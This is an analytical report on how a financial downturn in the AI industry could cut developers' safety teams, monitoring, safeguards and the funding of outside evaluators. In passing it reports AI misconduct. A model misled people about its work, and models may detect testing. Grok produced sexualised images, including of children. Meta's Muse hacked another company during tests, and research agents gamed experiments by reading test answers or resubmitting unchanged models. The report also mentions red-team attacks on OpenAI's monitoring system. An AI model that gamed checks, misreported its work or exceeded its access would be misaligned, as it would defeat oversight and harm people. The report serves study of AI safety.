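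A company that uses its own models internally is in effect its own customer, and it has some reason to watch its agents because it would suffer if one sabotaged its code. But the researchers who use those agents are under pressure to work quickly, and they would notice a delay for checks sooner than a subtle flaw in the next model. One of Calvin's complaints about Anthropic is that its "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on internal use. California's law does require large developers to report on their assessments of the risk from internal use.

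The July break-ins happened during tests, not while agents were working for customers. A company that funded only the safety work its customers wanted would have had little reason to monitor agents closely during tests.

### Twitter's advertisers and Grok's users

Twitter's paying customers were advertisers, who could see the results of its cuts because their ads appeared beside posts that moderators had missed. Many stopped buying ads within weeks of Elon Musk's takeover in 2022, and in July 2023 Musk said advertising revenue had fallen by about half. The company kept cutting moderators for at least two more years, although under the product-quality argument it should have rebuilt its trust-and-safety staff. In August 2024 it sued several advertisers and an industry group over what it called an illegal boycott.

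Some advertisers later returned anyway. Many had objected to Musk's own posts as well as to hateful content, so hiring moderators might not have brought them back. Musk also had firm views on moderation, and few owners would give up so much income for theirs. The case still shows that a company may not rebuild its safety team after losing customers, even when they say clearly why they are leaving. Rebuilding costs money, and the company has less of it after customers leave.

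Some of xAI's customers wanted harmful output from its product. Around the start of 2026, users of its chatbot Grok asked it to undress women in photographs, and some asked for sexualised images of children. Grok produced large numbers of these images and posted many publicly on X. xAI's safety team was already small, and several of its members had reportedly left in the preceding weeks. The company first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which briefly made the harmful feature a benefit of subscribing. Days later it blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

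By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain and California had opened investigations. The EU opened one later in January. Government pressure changed the product, and there is little sign that paying users asked for the change. The scandal did not deter investors. xAI announced a $20 billion funding round on 6 January, while the scandal was under way, and SpaceX, which then bought xAI, listed its shares in June at a valuation of about $1.7 trillion. Most of SpaceX's value lies in rockets and satellites, so the listing shows only that the scandal was too small to matter to its shareholders.

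### Whether customers can tell

Even customers who care about safety may be unable to tell how safe a product is. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority once in every 10,000 tasks, and the rate doubles after the developer cuts its monitoring team. A business that ran 10,000 tasks would expect one incident before the cut and two after it. It would have about a 26 percent chance of seeing two or more even if the rate hadn't changed, so its own experience would tell it very little. A developer that handled 100 million tasks would expect 10,000 incidents before the cut and 20,000 after, and would notice the change at once. It would have less of this evidence if some customers insisted that it keep none of their data.

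The arithmetic also depends on someone recognising each incident, which is harder when a model misleads people about its work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. Developers have a similar problem. Anthropic told investors that models may realise when they are being tested, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It added that some abilities may appear only after release, when it might have to withdraw or retrain a model at great expense.

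Businesses rely on reputation, published reports and the judgement of outside evaluators to assess how safe an AI product is. A reputation lasts for some time after the work that earned it has stopped, so a company under pressure can save money immediately by cutting safety work, though it may lose customers later. Managers who doubt the company will survive the year may accept that trade-off.

### Cheaper models in a downturn

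A downturn would also make customers more sensitive to price. Axios reported in June 2026, before the sell-off, that companies were rethinking their AI spending and looking at cheaper models. OpenAI charged 20 percent less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site The Geek. OpenAI says the new model needs fewer tokens (the units of text it charges for) to do complex work, so the price cut may reflect greater efficiency as well as competition.

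How much lower prices threaten safeguards depends on what the safeguards cost. Suppose a developer charges $100 for work that costs $60 in computing. Anthropic's first published version of its misuse filters, in 2025, added about 24 percent to computing costs, which here would be $14.40, leaving a margin of $25.60. If competition forced the price down to $80, the margin would fall to $5.60, and switching the filters off would more than triple it. A version from early 2026 added only about 1 percent. Switching that version off after the same price cut would raise the margin by just 3 percent, and few managers would risk a scandal for so little. Research that makes safeguards cheaper therefore makes companies more likely to keep them during a price war, but a company has to pay for that research before the price war begins.

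In a downturn, refused requests would become a bigger problem than computing costs. A developer with more demand than chips loses little when a biologist or a security firm leaves because its model is overcautious, since another customer takes the capacity. When the developer has idle chips, it loses revenue with each departure, and the sales staff will know which filter caused it. Some of those customers would move to open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers without the developer's filters or monitoring.

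## Outside evaluators and the donors and governments that fund them

Outside evaluators can expose a developer that has quietly cut its own testing, because they test its models themselves or check its claims against its records. They need funding that the developer doesn't control, and they need the developer to give them access to its models or records, but they could lose either in a downturn.

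### Who they are and who pays them

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started METR in 2022 as part of the Alignment Research Center, and it later became a separate non-profit. It measures what AI agents can do unaided and reviews developers' risk reports. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it access to their models and free use of them. Donors cover its other costs. In October 2024 METR received about $17 million of a $38 million grant shared with the research organisation RAND (METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024)). METR says it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If each employee cost $600,000 a year including computing, that would pay for about 60 people for two years. Barnes says METR has struggled to hire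 enough researchers despite its funding (Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*).

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, has had more varied income. The UK government's institute contracted it to develop tests for deception, and it has worked with several AI companies, including OpenAI, for which it attacked a product before launch to find weaknesses (Apollo Research). At the end of 2024 it could hire its first-choice candidates, but it was still looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums each year, and its leaders spent much of their time fundraising (Apollo Research (2024)). It now also offers a monitoring product called Watcher.

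Redwood Research, a small non-profit in California, studies how to use models safely even if they can't be trusted. One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published the results in October 2026.

Irregular is an Israeli company that AI developers pay to test their models' hacking abilities. Its fees are part of the uncommitted spending that a developer would cut first. OpenAI has said that it offers outside assessors payment or free use of its models, that some decline payment, and that payment never depends on the result.

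| Evaluator | Main source of money | Published amounts |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, but not employees of frontier developers | About $71 million committed in the six months to August 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Donors, government contracts, customers | Sought recurring seven-figure gifts in December 2024 |
| Redwood Research | Donors | About $25 million from its largest donor, 2021–2023 |
| Irregular | Developers and venture investors | $80 million raised in 2025 |
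| UK AI Security Institute | British government | About £66 million a year in 2025 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US government | Up to $10 million in its first year |

An evaluator with several sources of income is still exposed to a downturn, because those sources may fall together. Suppose an evaluator gets 60 percent of its income from donors and 40 percent from developers. If donors give 30 percent less and developers cut their contracts by 43 percent, as in the earlier example of a squeezed budget, the evaluator loses 35 percent of its income.

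### Why donations could fall at the same time

The largest donor to AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The research group Epoch AI depends heavily on Coefficient. Epoch AI's *Funders*, which lists gifts of $70,000 or more, includes $8.5 million from Coefficient for general support in April 2025 and another $22.7 million in October 2026, the month the sell-off began.

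Falling technology shares have reduced this donor's giving before. In 2022, as Meta's share price collapsed, Open Philanthropy estimated that its available assets had fallen by about 40 percent. It cut its planned gifts that year to charities recommended by GiveWell from $500 million to $350 million, although those charities mostly work on global health and their need for money had not changed.

Anthropic's success has tied safety donations more closely to AI. Moskovitz and Tuna invested in the company's first funding round in 2021 and reportedly moved a stake worth $500 million into a non-profit vehicle in 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another major safety donor, led the same round. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all seven founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would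 match. That match led to the $2.0 billion charge in Anthropic's third quarter. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about AI's dangers, has also pledged to donate his equity, according to Mowshowitz.

Press estimates before the listing put each founder's stake at a little under 2 percent. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion, seven stakes of 1.8 percent would be worth $126 billion, and the 80 percent they have pledged would be about $100 billion. That is more than a thousand times what METR raised in its record half-year. But a rise in the share price like the one between 25 November and 3 December would add more than $60 billion to the value of the pledges, and a fall could remove as much.

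A downturn would reduce these gifts less if donors have already handed over the shares. A founder can postpone or break a pledge. Donors can't take back shares already in a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can only go to charity, but they can leave them there for years, and many would presumably wait for the price to recover before selling. Employees of newly listed companies also usually can't sell for several months, so much of the expected money may not reach charities until well into 2027.

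Evaluators can't accept all of this money. METR refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies (METR). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its criteria, which includes not holding equity in the company being evaluated. METR's policy protects its credibility and makes it less exposed to Anthropic's share price. METR could still benefit indirectly if Anthropic employees fund other safety groups, leaving independent donors with more to give METR. If those gifts stopped, the other groups would compete with METR for the same independent donors.

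### The collapse of FTX

The AI safety field has suddenly lost a major donor before. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to support work on the long-term future, including AI safety. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million.

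FTX ran out of money in early November, when customers tried to withdraw deposits that it had secretly lent to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. On 10 November the Future Fund's staff resigned, saying that the fund would probably never pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some recipients had already hired people or left jobs because of those promises.

Grants that had already been paid were also at risk. A bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover money it gave away before it failed, generally for at least the previous two years if the payments were part of a fraud. Recipients therefore did not know whether they could spend what they had. The Alignment Research Center, METR's parent at the time, announced that it would return a $1.25 million grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Effective Ventures,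 the umbrella charity for several related projects, agreed in December 2023 to repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its affiliates in 2022. FTX's administrators also sought records from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that had received $6.5 million.

Open Philanthropy was the obvious replacement, but its own assets had just shrunk. It paused most new commitments to work on the long-term future in November 2022 and resumed in January 2023 with a higher standard that only about half of its recent spending in the area would have met. It did invite applications from people who had lost Future Fund grants. Tallinn continued to fund safety groups. Late in 2023, two smaller funds that supported individual researchers and community projects were still appealing for donations, and Open Philanthropy offered $2 for every $1 they raised.

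The recovery has no clear date. The immediate freeze lasted under three months, but the fear of repayment lasted more than a year, and almost two years passed before METR received its first $17 million from the shared grant. Apollo was still having trouble finding long-term donors in December 2024, though other young charities have that problem even in good years.

The recovery may also have been unusually quick. ChatGPT came out 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy and brought AI safety new attention from governments and donors. Meta's shares almost tripled in 2023, which restored much of Moskovitz's fortune. FTX had bought about 8 percent of Anthropic for $500 million, and the administrators sold the stake in 2024 for roughly $1.3 billion to help repay customers. In an AI downturn, Meta and Anthropic shares would be falling instead. But a downturn would probably not involve fraud on FTX's scale,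 so recipients would have less reason to fear having to return money.

METR's $71 million consists of commitments, the same kind of funding that FTX's grantees lost. METR's donors seem far more reliable than FTX, which was fraudulent, but a donor who planned to pay in instalments from technology shares might still ask for more time in a downturn.

### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators had long worked with informal access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that Anthropic and OpenAI had provided non-public access and computing credits for pilot tests, but third-party evaluators still needed formal arrangements and access commitments. They also usually saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident,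 which arose much earlier in development. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers who investigated the incident were on site for six days in total and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later OpenAI published its conditions for outside assessors, which included time to fix problems before anyone published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Both companies then sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

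Anthropic came closer to keeping its promise. By 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still couldn't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. In November METR published a study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the study as heavily redacted.

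Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report, needs approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, but does not report this for any other embedded evaluator. Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, and the two companies run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

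OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its terms differ for each of the four organisations:

| Assessor | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; approved contacts only |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second study of its monitoring | METR sets priorities within agreed access |
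| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| Goodfire | Analysing models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, says its access is not "employee-like". It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though an unredacted report goes to the OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. He calls the four organisations good choices but thinks Goodfire's work looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more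 than $5 billion.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). That is a fair defence of a pilot, but it should be judged by whether the next round gives wider access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

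### What a company would save by ending the access

Ending the unpaid arrangements would save very little. If hosting six evaluators takes two full-time engineers, at $1 million each, and $5 million of computing a year, the total of $7 million is about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's personnel costs at the rate of early 2026. Slowing the work with Accenture could save a company short of cash a substantial amount. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, though this covers more than evaluation.

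These arrangements cost little to keep, but they are also easy to let lapse. Transluce's pilot should end in mid-January 2027 and Apollo's around March, while OpenAI is trying to raise money and preparing to list its shares. Without expelling any evaluators, OpenAI could put off the next agreement or approve fewer requests for access, citing the reasons it gives now, such as security and intellectual property. An unflattering report just before a listing might also alarm investors, and avoiding that is probably a stronger motive than the savings.

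OpenAI also has reasons to continue. The programme supports its commitments under the White House accord, and California sued the company in the week of the announcement, citing 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Sending evaluators away during that lawsuit would look very bad. Legal duties to admit outsiders protect evaluators' access less, because the EU Code has exceptions and Illinois's audits don't start until 2028. According to Wiblin, Anthropic has offered to change its draft federal bill so that states can set standards for evaluators, but such standards don't oblige a company to let evaluators in.

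Layoffs could also unintentionally reduce outside evaluators' access, because evaluators need people inside the developer who can find the right records and explain them. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had been its technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. A developer that cut its safety staff by a third could easily lose several such people, even if evaluators were still allowed on site.

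### Whether public institutes are steadier

Governments don't depend on venture investors or the price of Anthropic's shares, so public institutes should be better protected than charities. The UK institute's record mostly supports this. It began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million and survived the change of government in 2024. The June 2025 spending review gave it £240 million and fixed departments' day-to-day budgets until 2028–29. No charity described here has published a comparable guarantee.

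The resources that support it have been less secure. In August 2024 the new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, which it revived ten months later. In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused it on national security and crime, dropping bias and freedom of speech. Most of its work on severe risks continued, so the change reduced its frontier safety work less than its work on responsible AI.

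The American institute has changed more. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million for its first year. Its director left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. Press reports warned that layoffs of recent hires at its parent agency could gut the institute, but the agency dismissed far fewer people than expected. In June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on security risks, American competitiveness and foreign models. The technology industry was booming at the time, so a shortage of money did not cause the change.

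Public budgets also tend to fall later than private ones. Britain's deep spending cuts came in 2010, two years after the financial crisis. They averaged 19 percent over four years for departments without special protection, but the government only froze the science budget in cash terms. If the same delay followed an AI crash in 2027, public institutes would keep testing through the worst of the crash and face cuts around 2029.

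Neither institute can fully make up for the loss of other evaluators. Both receive unreleased models mainly through voluntary agreements, so a developer that stopped outside testing could end theirs too, though offending a government is riskier than offending a charity. The institutes also support other evaluators, so a cut to public budgets would reach some non-profits as well. METR lists partnerships with the UK institute and technical assistance to the EU's AI Office, and Apollo has earned money from the UK institute.

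### Money or access first

Commercial testers and small non-profits would probably lose money first, because their customers can stop ordering within months and they have little in reserve. METR has money for some time but would probably lose access first, since it depends on agreements that developers can narrow at any renewal. Its published summaries already have gaps. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but it lists no evaluation summary for GPT-6 Astra, which came out between them. This could be due to METR's shortage of staff as easily as to a decision by OpenAI.

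If METR lost access to developers' internal models, it could still run tests like those it ran on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. But it could not do work like its first Frontier Risk Report, which drew on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR's *Progress Report* (2026)). Evaluators short of money can also lose access, because developers won't share secrets with an organisation that can't protect them. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models. It believes no sensitive information was exposed, but defending against such attacks costs money every year.

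A downturn might ease METR's shortage of researchers. If developers laid off experienced safety staff, METR, which has $71 million in commitments, could hire some of them, provided its donors paid what they had promised. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so its former employees might have to wait before assessing the company, but they could work on other developers' models sooner.

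## What each function would lose in three kinds of downturn

No frontier developer has yet been through a downturn, so the losses given below for each kind of safety work are estimates. They are judgements based mainly on the 2022–2024 cuts and on legal and customer requirements, and no outside source has made or checked them. They cover a market correction that leaves a developer with cash in reserve, a funding contraction that forces it to cut a fifth of its staff, and the failure of a developer that a richer company then absorbs.

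### A correction with cash in reserve

Anthropic has been in the first of these positions since its listing. Its market value reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading and had fallen to about $1.3 trillion by the end of November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. The first group came mainly from the teams that train models and run them for customers.

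If "dozens" means 30 or 40, the transfers amount to about 2.5 percent of Anthropic's staff. They could have doubled the 119 safety employees that Glass.ai counted in March, though the two figures define safety work differently. Anthropic therefore greatly expanded its safety work during a sell-off.

Cash made this possible but does not explain it, because Amodei had called for slower development in September, before share prices fell. He would probably have done much the same without a correction. The transfers may also be temporary, since their stated purpose is to prepare for a training run in January. The reserve is limited too, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it may need to borrow, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026), an AFP report. That report puts the proceeds of the listing at $91 billion, while KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in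 training company's latest AI model* puts them at $81 billion. Either sum would cover about a year of the company's computing commitments.

Google DeepMind's position may be weaker than Alphabet's size suggests. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) cites a European Central Bank finding that free cash flow turned negative this year at most of the giant American cloud companies because they spent more on AI than their operations brought in. These companies increasingly borrow to fill the gap. If Alphabet is among them, nervous bond investors could affect DeepMind's budget even while Alphabet's other businesses do well.

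If the downturn were only a correction, safety teams would probably lose few jobs. They would still face the kind of reorganisation that OpenAI carried out during the boom, and still compete with other teams for chips.

### A funding contraction that removes a fifth of the staff

Suppose a developer with 5,000 employees, 250 of them in safety, lays off 1,000 people, or 20 percent. The number of safety jobs lost depends on the relative cut, which is the percentage of safety staff laid off divided by the percentage of all staff laid off.

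| Relative cut | Safety jobs lost | Safety staff left | Share of the remaining 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20 (8%) | 230 | 5.8% |
| 1 | 50 (20%) | 200 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 100 (40%) | 150 | 3.8% |

The lowest ratio, 0.4, is for all of X's trust-and-safety staff. That group probably included many contractors who reviewed posts every day, and a frontier developer has few people in comparable jobs apart from the analysts who review suspicious accounts. X also made those cuts over about a year.

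A ratio of 1 is close to the 1.1 for X's safety engineers, who are more like frontier safety staff because they built technical systems. But X cut three-quarters of its workforce, so it lost 80 percent of those engineers, compared with a loss of 20 percent in the example here. X's owner also disliked moderation, and no leading developer's chief executive has expressed a similar dislike of safety work.

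Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, which did research and ran no daily operations, had a ratio of 1.9. Alignment researchers are in much the same position. But that ratio was close to the highest possible, since the team lost 17 of its 18 members. If the developer in the example cut the same share of its safety staff, it would dismiss about 236 of the 250, a ratio of 4.7. It is unclear whether the ratio or the percentage lost is the better guide, and the two give very different answers.

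A relative cut between 1 and 1.5 for the whole safety function, or 50 to 75 jobs, seems the most likely outcome. Legal duties and paying customers would protect some of the work, but much of the research has neither protection, so the losses would be uneven. No developer publishes the sizes of its safety teams, but as an invented example, the 250 might consist of 30 people in governance, 80 in safeguards, 60 evaluators and 80 alignment researchers. If the company dismissed 50, with none from governance and only 8 from safeguards, the other 42 would come from the 140 evaluators and alignment researchers, a 30 percent cut. If it dismissed 100, with 16 from safeguards and again none from governance, those two groups would lose 60 percent.

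Laying off evaluators could also make the remaining tests more dangerous. Meta disclosed in August that its Muse model had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing by Irregular, after a misconfiguration gave the model access to the internet (KTVU). A smaller team with the same deadlines would be more likely to make this kind of mistake.

Layoffs on this scale would do little to help a developer's finances. At Anthropic's rate of spending in early 2026, a fifth of personnel costs is about $1.3 billion a year, less than 2 percent of the $70.7 billion in commitments that fall due in the twelve months after September. A company that could not pay commitments of that size would need new investors, easier contract terms or a buyer. It might lay off staff mainly to persuade investors that it was controlling costs, and if that failed, a takeover could follow within months.

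### A failed developer absorbed by a richer one

The nearest precedent involved a small company, Inflection AI. In March 2024 Microsoft hired its co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its roughly 70 employees, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, largely for the right to use its models. Eight months earlier Inflection had been one of seven companies to make voluntary safety commitments at the White House. It survived as a business selling AI to other companies, but without most of the people who would have carried out those commitments.

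The Inflection case is a better guide to the form such a deal would take than to what would happen to a large safety team. Microsoft did not buy the company, so the models did not change owner, and a similar deal might not trigger New York's re-registration rule. The case also suggests that a buyer can hire the people it wants without taking on the failed company's promises, including any duties in its charter.

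Suppose two developers have 250 safety staff each, and one fails and is bought by the other. If the buyer keeps 100 of the failed company's safety staff, the combined total falls from 500 to 350, a loss of 30 percent. If the buyer also retires the failed company's models, the safety staff for each family of models would rise from 250 to 350, allowing more safety work per model. But the industry would have one fewer group with its own testing methods, and two groups with different methods are more likely to find a flaw than a single larger one.

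The riskiest time would probably be between the money running out and the deal closing, when experienced staff would be leaving but customers would still be using the models. An administrator would have good reason to guard the weights, which might be the most valuable thing left to sell, but less reason to keep paying analysts to look for abuse.

### The projection for each kind of work

In the table, high confidence means roughly an 85 percent chance that the predicted direction is right, medium means 70 percent, and low means 55 percent. Weight security and outside evaluation have their own rows because they have different funders or are kept for different reasons.

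| Function | Correction with cash in reserve | Funding contraction, a fifth of staff cut | Failure and takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Steady or up, through transfers of staff; medium. A company with cash can move people from model training, as Anthropic did. | Down by more than the company average, through dismissal and less computing power; medium. The law requires little of this work, and customers would not notice its absence. | Down sharply, through dismissal; medium. The buyer would want the best-known researchers but already has its own research programme. |
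| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Steady; medium. The company still releases models and needs results for each of them. | Down, through fewer or shorter tests; high. Laws require testing but mostly leave its amount and difficulty to the developer. | Down in total, through dismissal, but perhaps up per model; low. The outcome depends on whether the buyer keeps the failed company's models on sale. |
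| Safeguards and monitoring | Steady or up; high. The filters run on every request, and the break-ins of 2026 have made monitoring more urgent. | Down by less than the company average, through slower upkeep and looser filters; medium. Customers want some protection, but a company with idle chips also wants fewer refusals. | Down briefly, then replaced by the buyer's own systems; medium. Running two sets of filters would cost more than running one. |
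| Safety governance | Steady; high. Regulators' deadlines do not move with share prices. | Slightly down, through dispersal into legal and research teams; medium. Someone must write the documents, but companies cut central advisory teams early in 2022. | Down sharply, through dismissal; high. The combined company needs one framework and one set of reports. |
| Weight security | Up; high. Anthropic set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models as its shares fell. | Steady; medium. Lenders and possible buyers would value the weights more than almost anything else the company owns. | Down during the handover, through departures; low. Staff may leave before the buyer has secured the files. |
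| Outside evaluation | Steady; medium. Access costs the developer little, and some agreements run into 2027. | Down, through cancelled contracts and narrower access; medium. Fees are easy to cancel, and evaluators may lose their contacts inside the company. | Down, through lapsed agreements; medium. The buyer has made no promises to the failed company's evaluators. |

### Models that do safety research

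The number of researchers would matter less if models could do their work. Two studies in 2026 tested this for alignment research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, a problem that resembles humans supervising a more capable AI. The score was the share of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's best possible performance that the training closed. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and closed 23 percent of the gap. After five more days and 800 combined hours of work, the copies of Claude had closed 97 percent, at a cost of about $18,000.

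Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, and found no statistically significant improvement, though it tested only one idea with a simple scoring method. Some copies tried to game the experiment. One that was supposed to predict whether pieces of code were correct ran them against tests and read off the answers.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set a broader task covering ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open-weight model. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, described it in a short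 paper, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five public benchmarks. Before each training run, another copy of Claude checked the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

The agents improved the small models on all ten failures. Their methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic's summary, and the best ones also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, allowing up to eight hours for each. Their proposals covered seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human one on all seven.

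This comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic compares the 85 percent of the gap that the agents closed with the 20 percent that the human proposals closed on average, but the agents' best method scored only 20 percent better than the best human one. The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than one researcher's eight-hour day, though the chips used for training would add to this.

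In an experiment closer to a developer's real work, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But Sonnet 5 optimised against the same automated audit that produced both scores, so the 65 percent may overstate how well the resulting model would behave elsewhere.

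Chen and colleagues point out that agents can improve only what someone has already learned to measure. New or rare failures have no benchmark. Others may appear only after a model has worked for days, which makes every experiment on them slow and expensive. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a lucky score. A monitor caught these cases afterwards, but the agents were not trying very hard to hide them.

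*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a danger that would grow as human researchers left. The paper argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to check, so automated work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The developer would then be confident that its next model was safe when it was not. This could happen even if no agent deliberately sabotaged the research.

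In a downturn, a company could use agents to keep up its alignment research on well-measured problems while laying off the people most likely to notice other problems. Managers would see benchmark scores rise as salary costs fell. Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea, and a manager looking for savings might conclude that the researchers were unnecessary. But people would still have to build the benchmarks and check that the results mean what they seem to. Evaluators do similar work, so a company that cut evaluation first would also get less from its automated researchers.

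### Fewer models to test

A developer short of money would probably train fewer or smaller models, so it would need fewer tests. If it cut its releases from six models a year to three and dismissed 40 percent of its evaluators, each model would still get 20 percent more evaluator time than before. On this view, some of the fall in evaluation shown in the table would be harmless.

Two things could offset the saving. A company can make an existing model more capable by giving it better tools or more computing power per task, and these improvements may not prompt new tests. Companies that survived a crash might also use cheap computing power to speed up their research, as Transformer suggests, although a general loss of investment could instead delay advanced AI. If the survivors sped up, their evaluators would have more to test while evaluators at the failed companies were losing their jobs.

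Cheap chips would probably not create many new frontier developers. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University argues that three-year-old chips, even sold cheaply, would not let newcomers challenge the technology giants, which can easily afford the latest hardware (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*). But old chips are good enough to run and modify open-weight models, and people who modify these models can remove their safeguards. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

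Open-weight releases might also continue through an American downturn, since Chinese companies produce many of the leading open-weight models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Bulletin that China is less exposed to an AI crash because its investment concentrates on using AI in manufacturing, logistics and public services. Outside evaluators and public institutes would largely be responsible for testing these open-weight models, and their budgets might be shrinking.

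### Where dismissed researchers would go

After the dot-com crash, according to Transformer, many skilled developers were looking for work at lower salaries than in the boom. A similar crash in AI could help safety organisations that have struggled to compete with AI companies' pay, and could bring in people from outside the field. At a relative cut of 1, the developer in the example would dismiss 50 safety staff and 950 other people. If one in twenty of the 950 took a safety job elsewhere, they would nearly equal the dismissed safety staff in number. But many of the 950 would be salespeople, and few of the rest would know how to run a dangerous-capability test.

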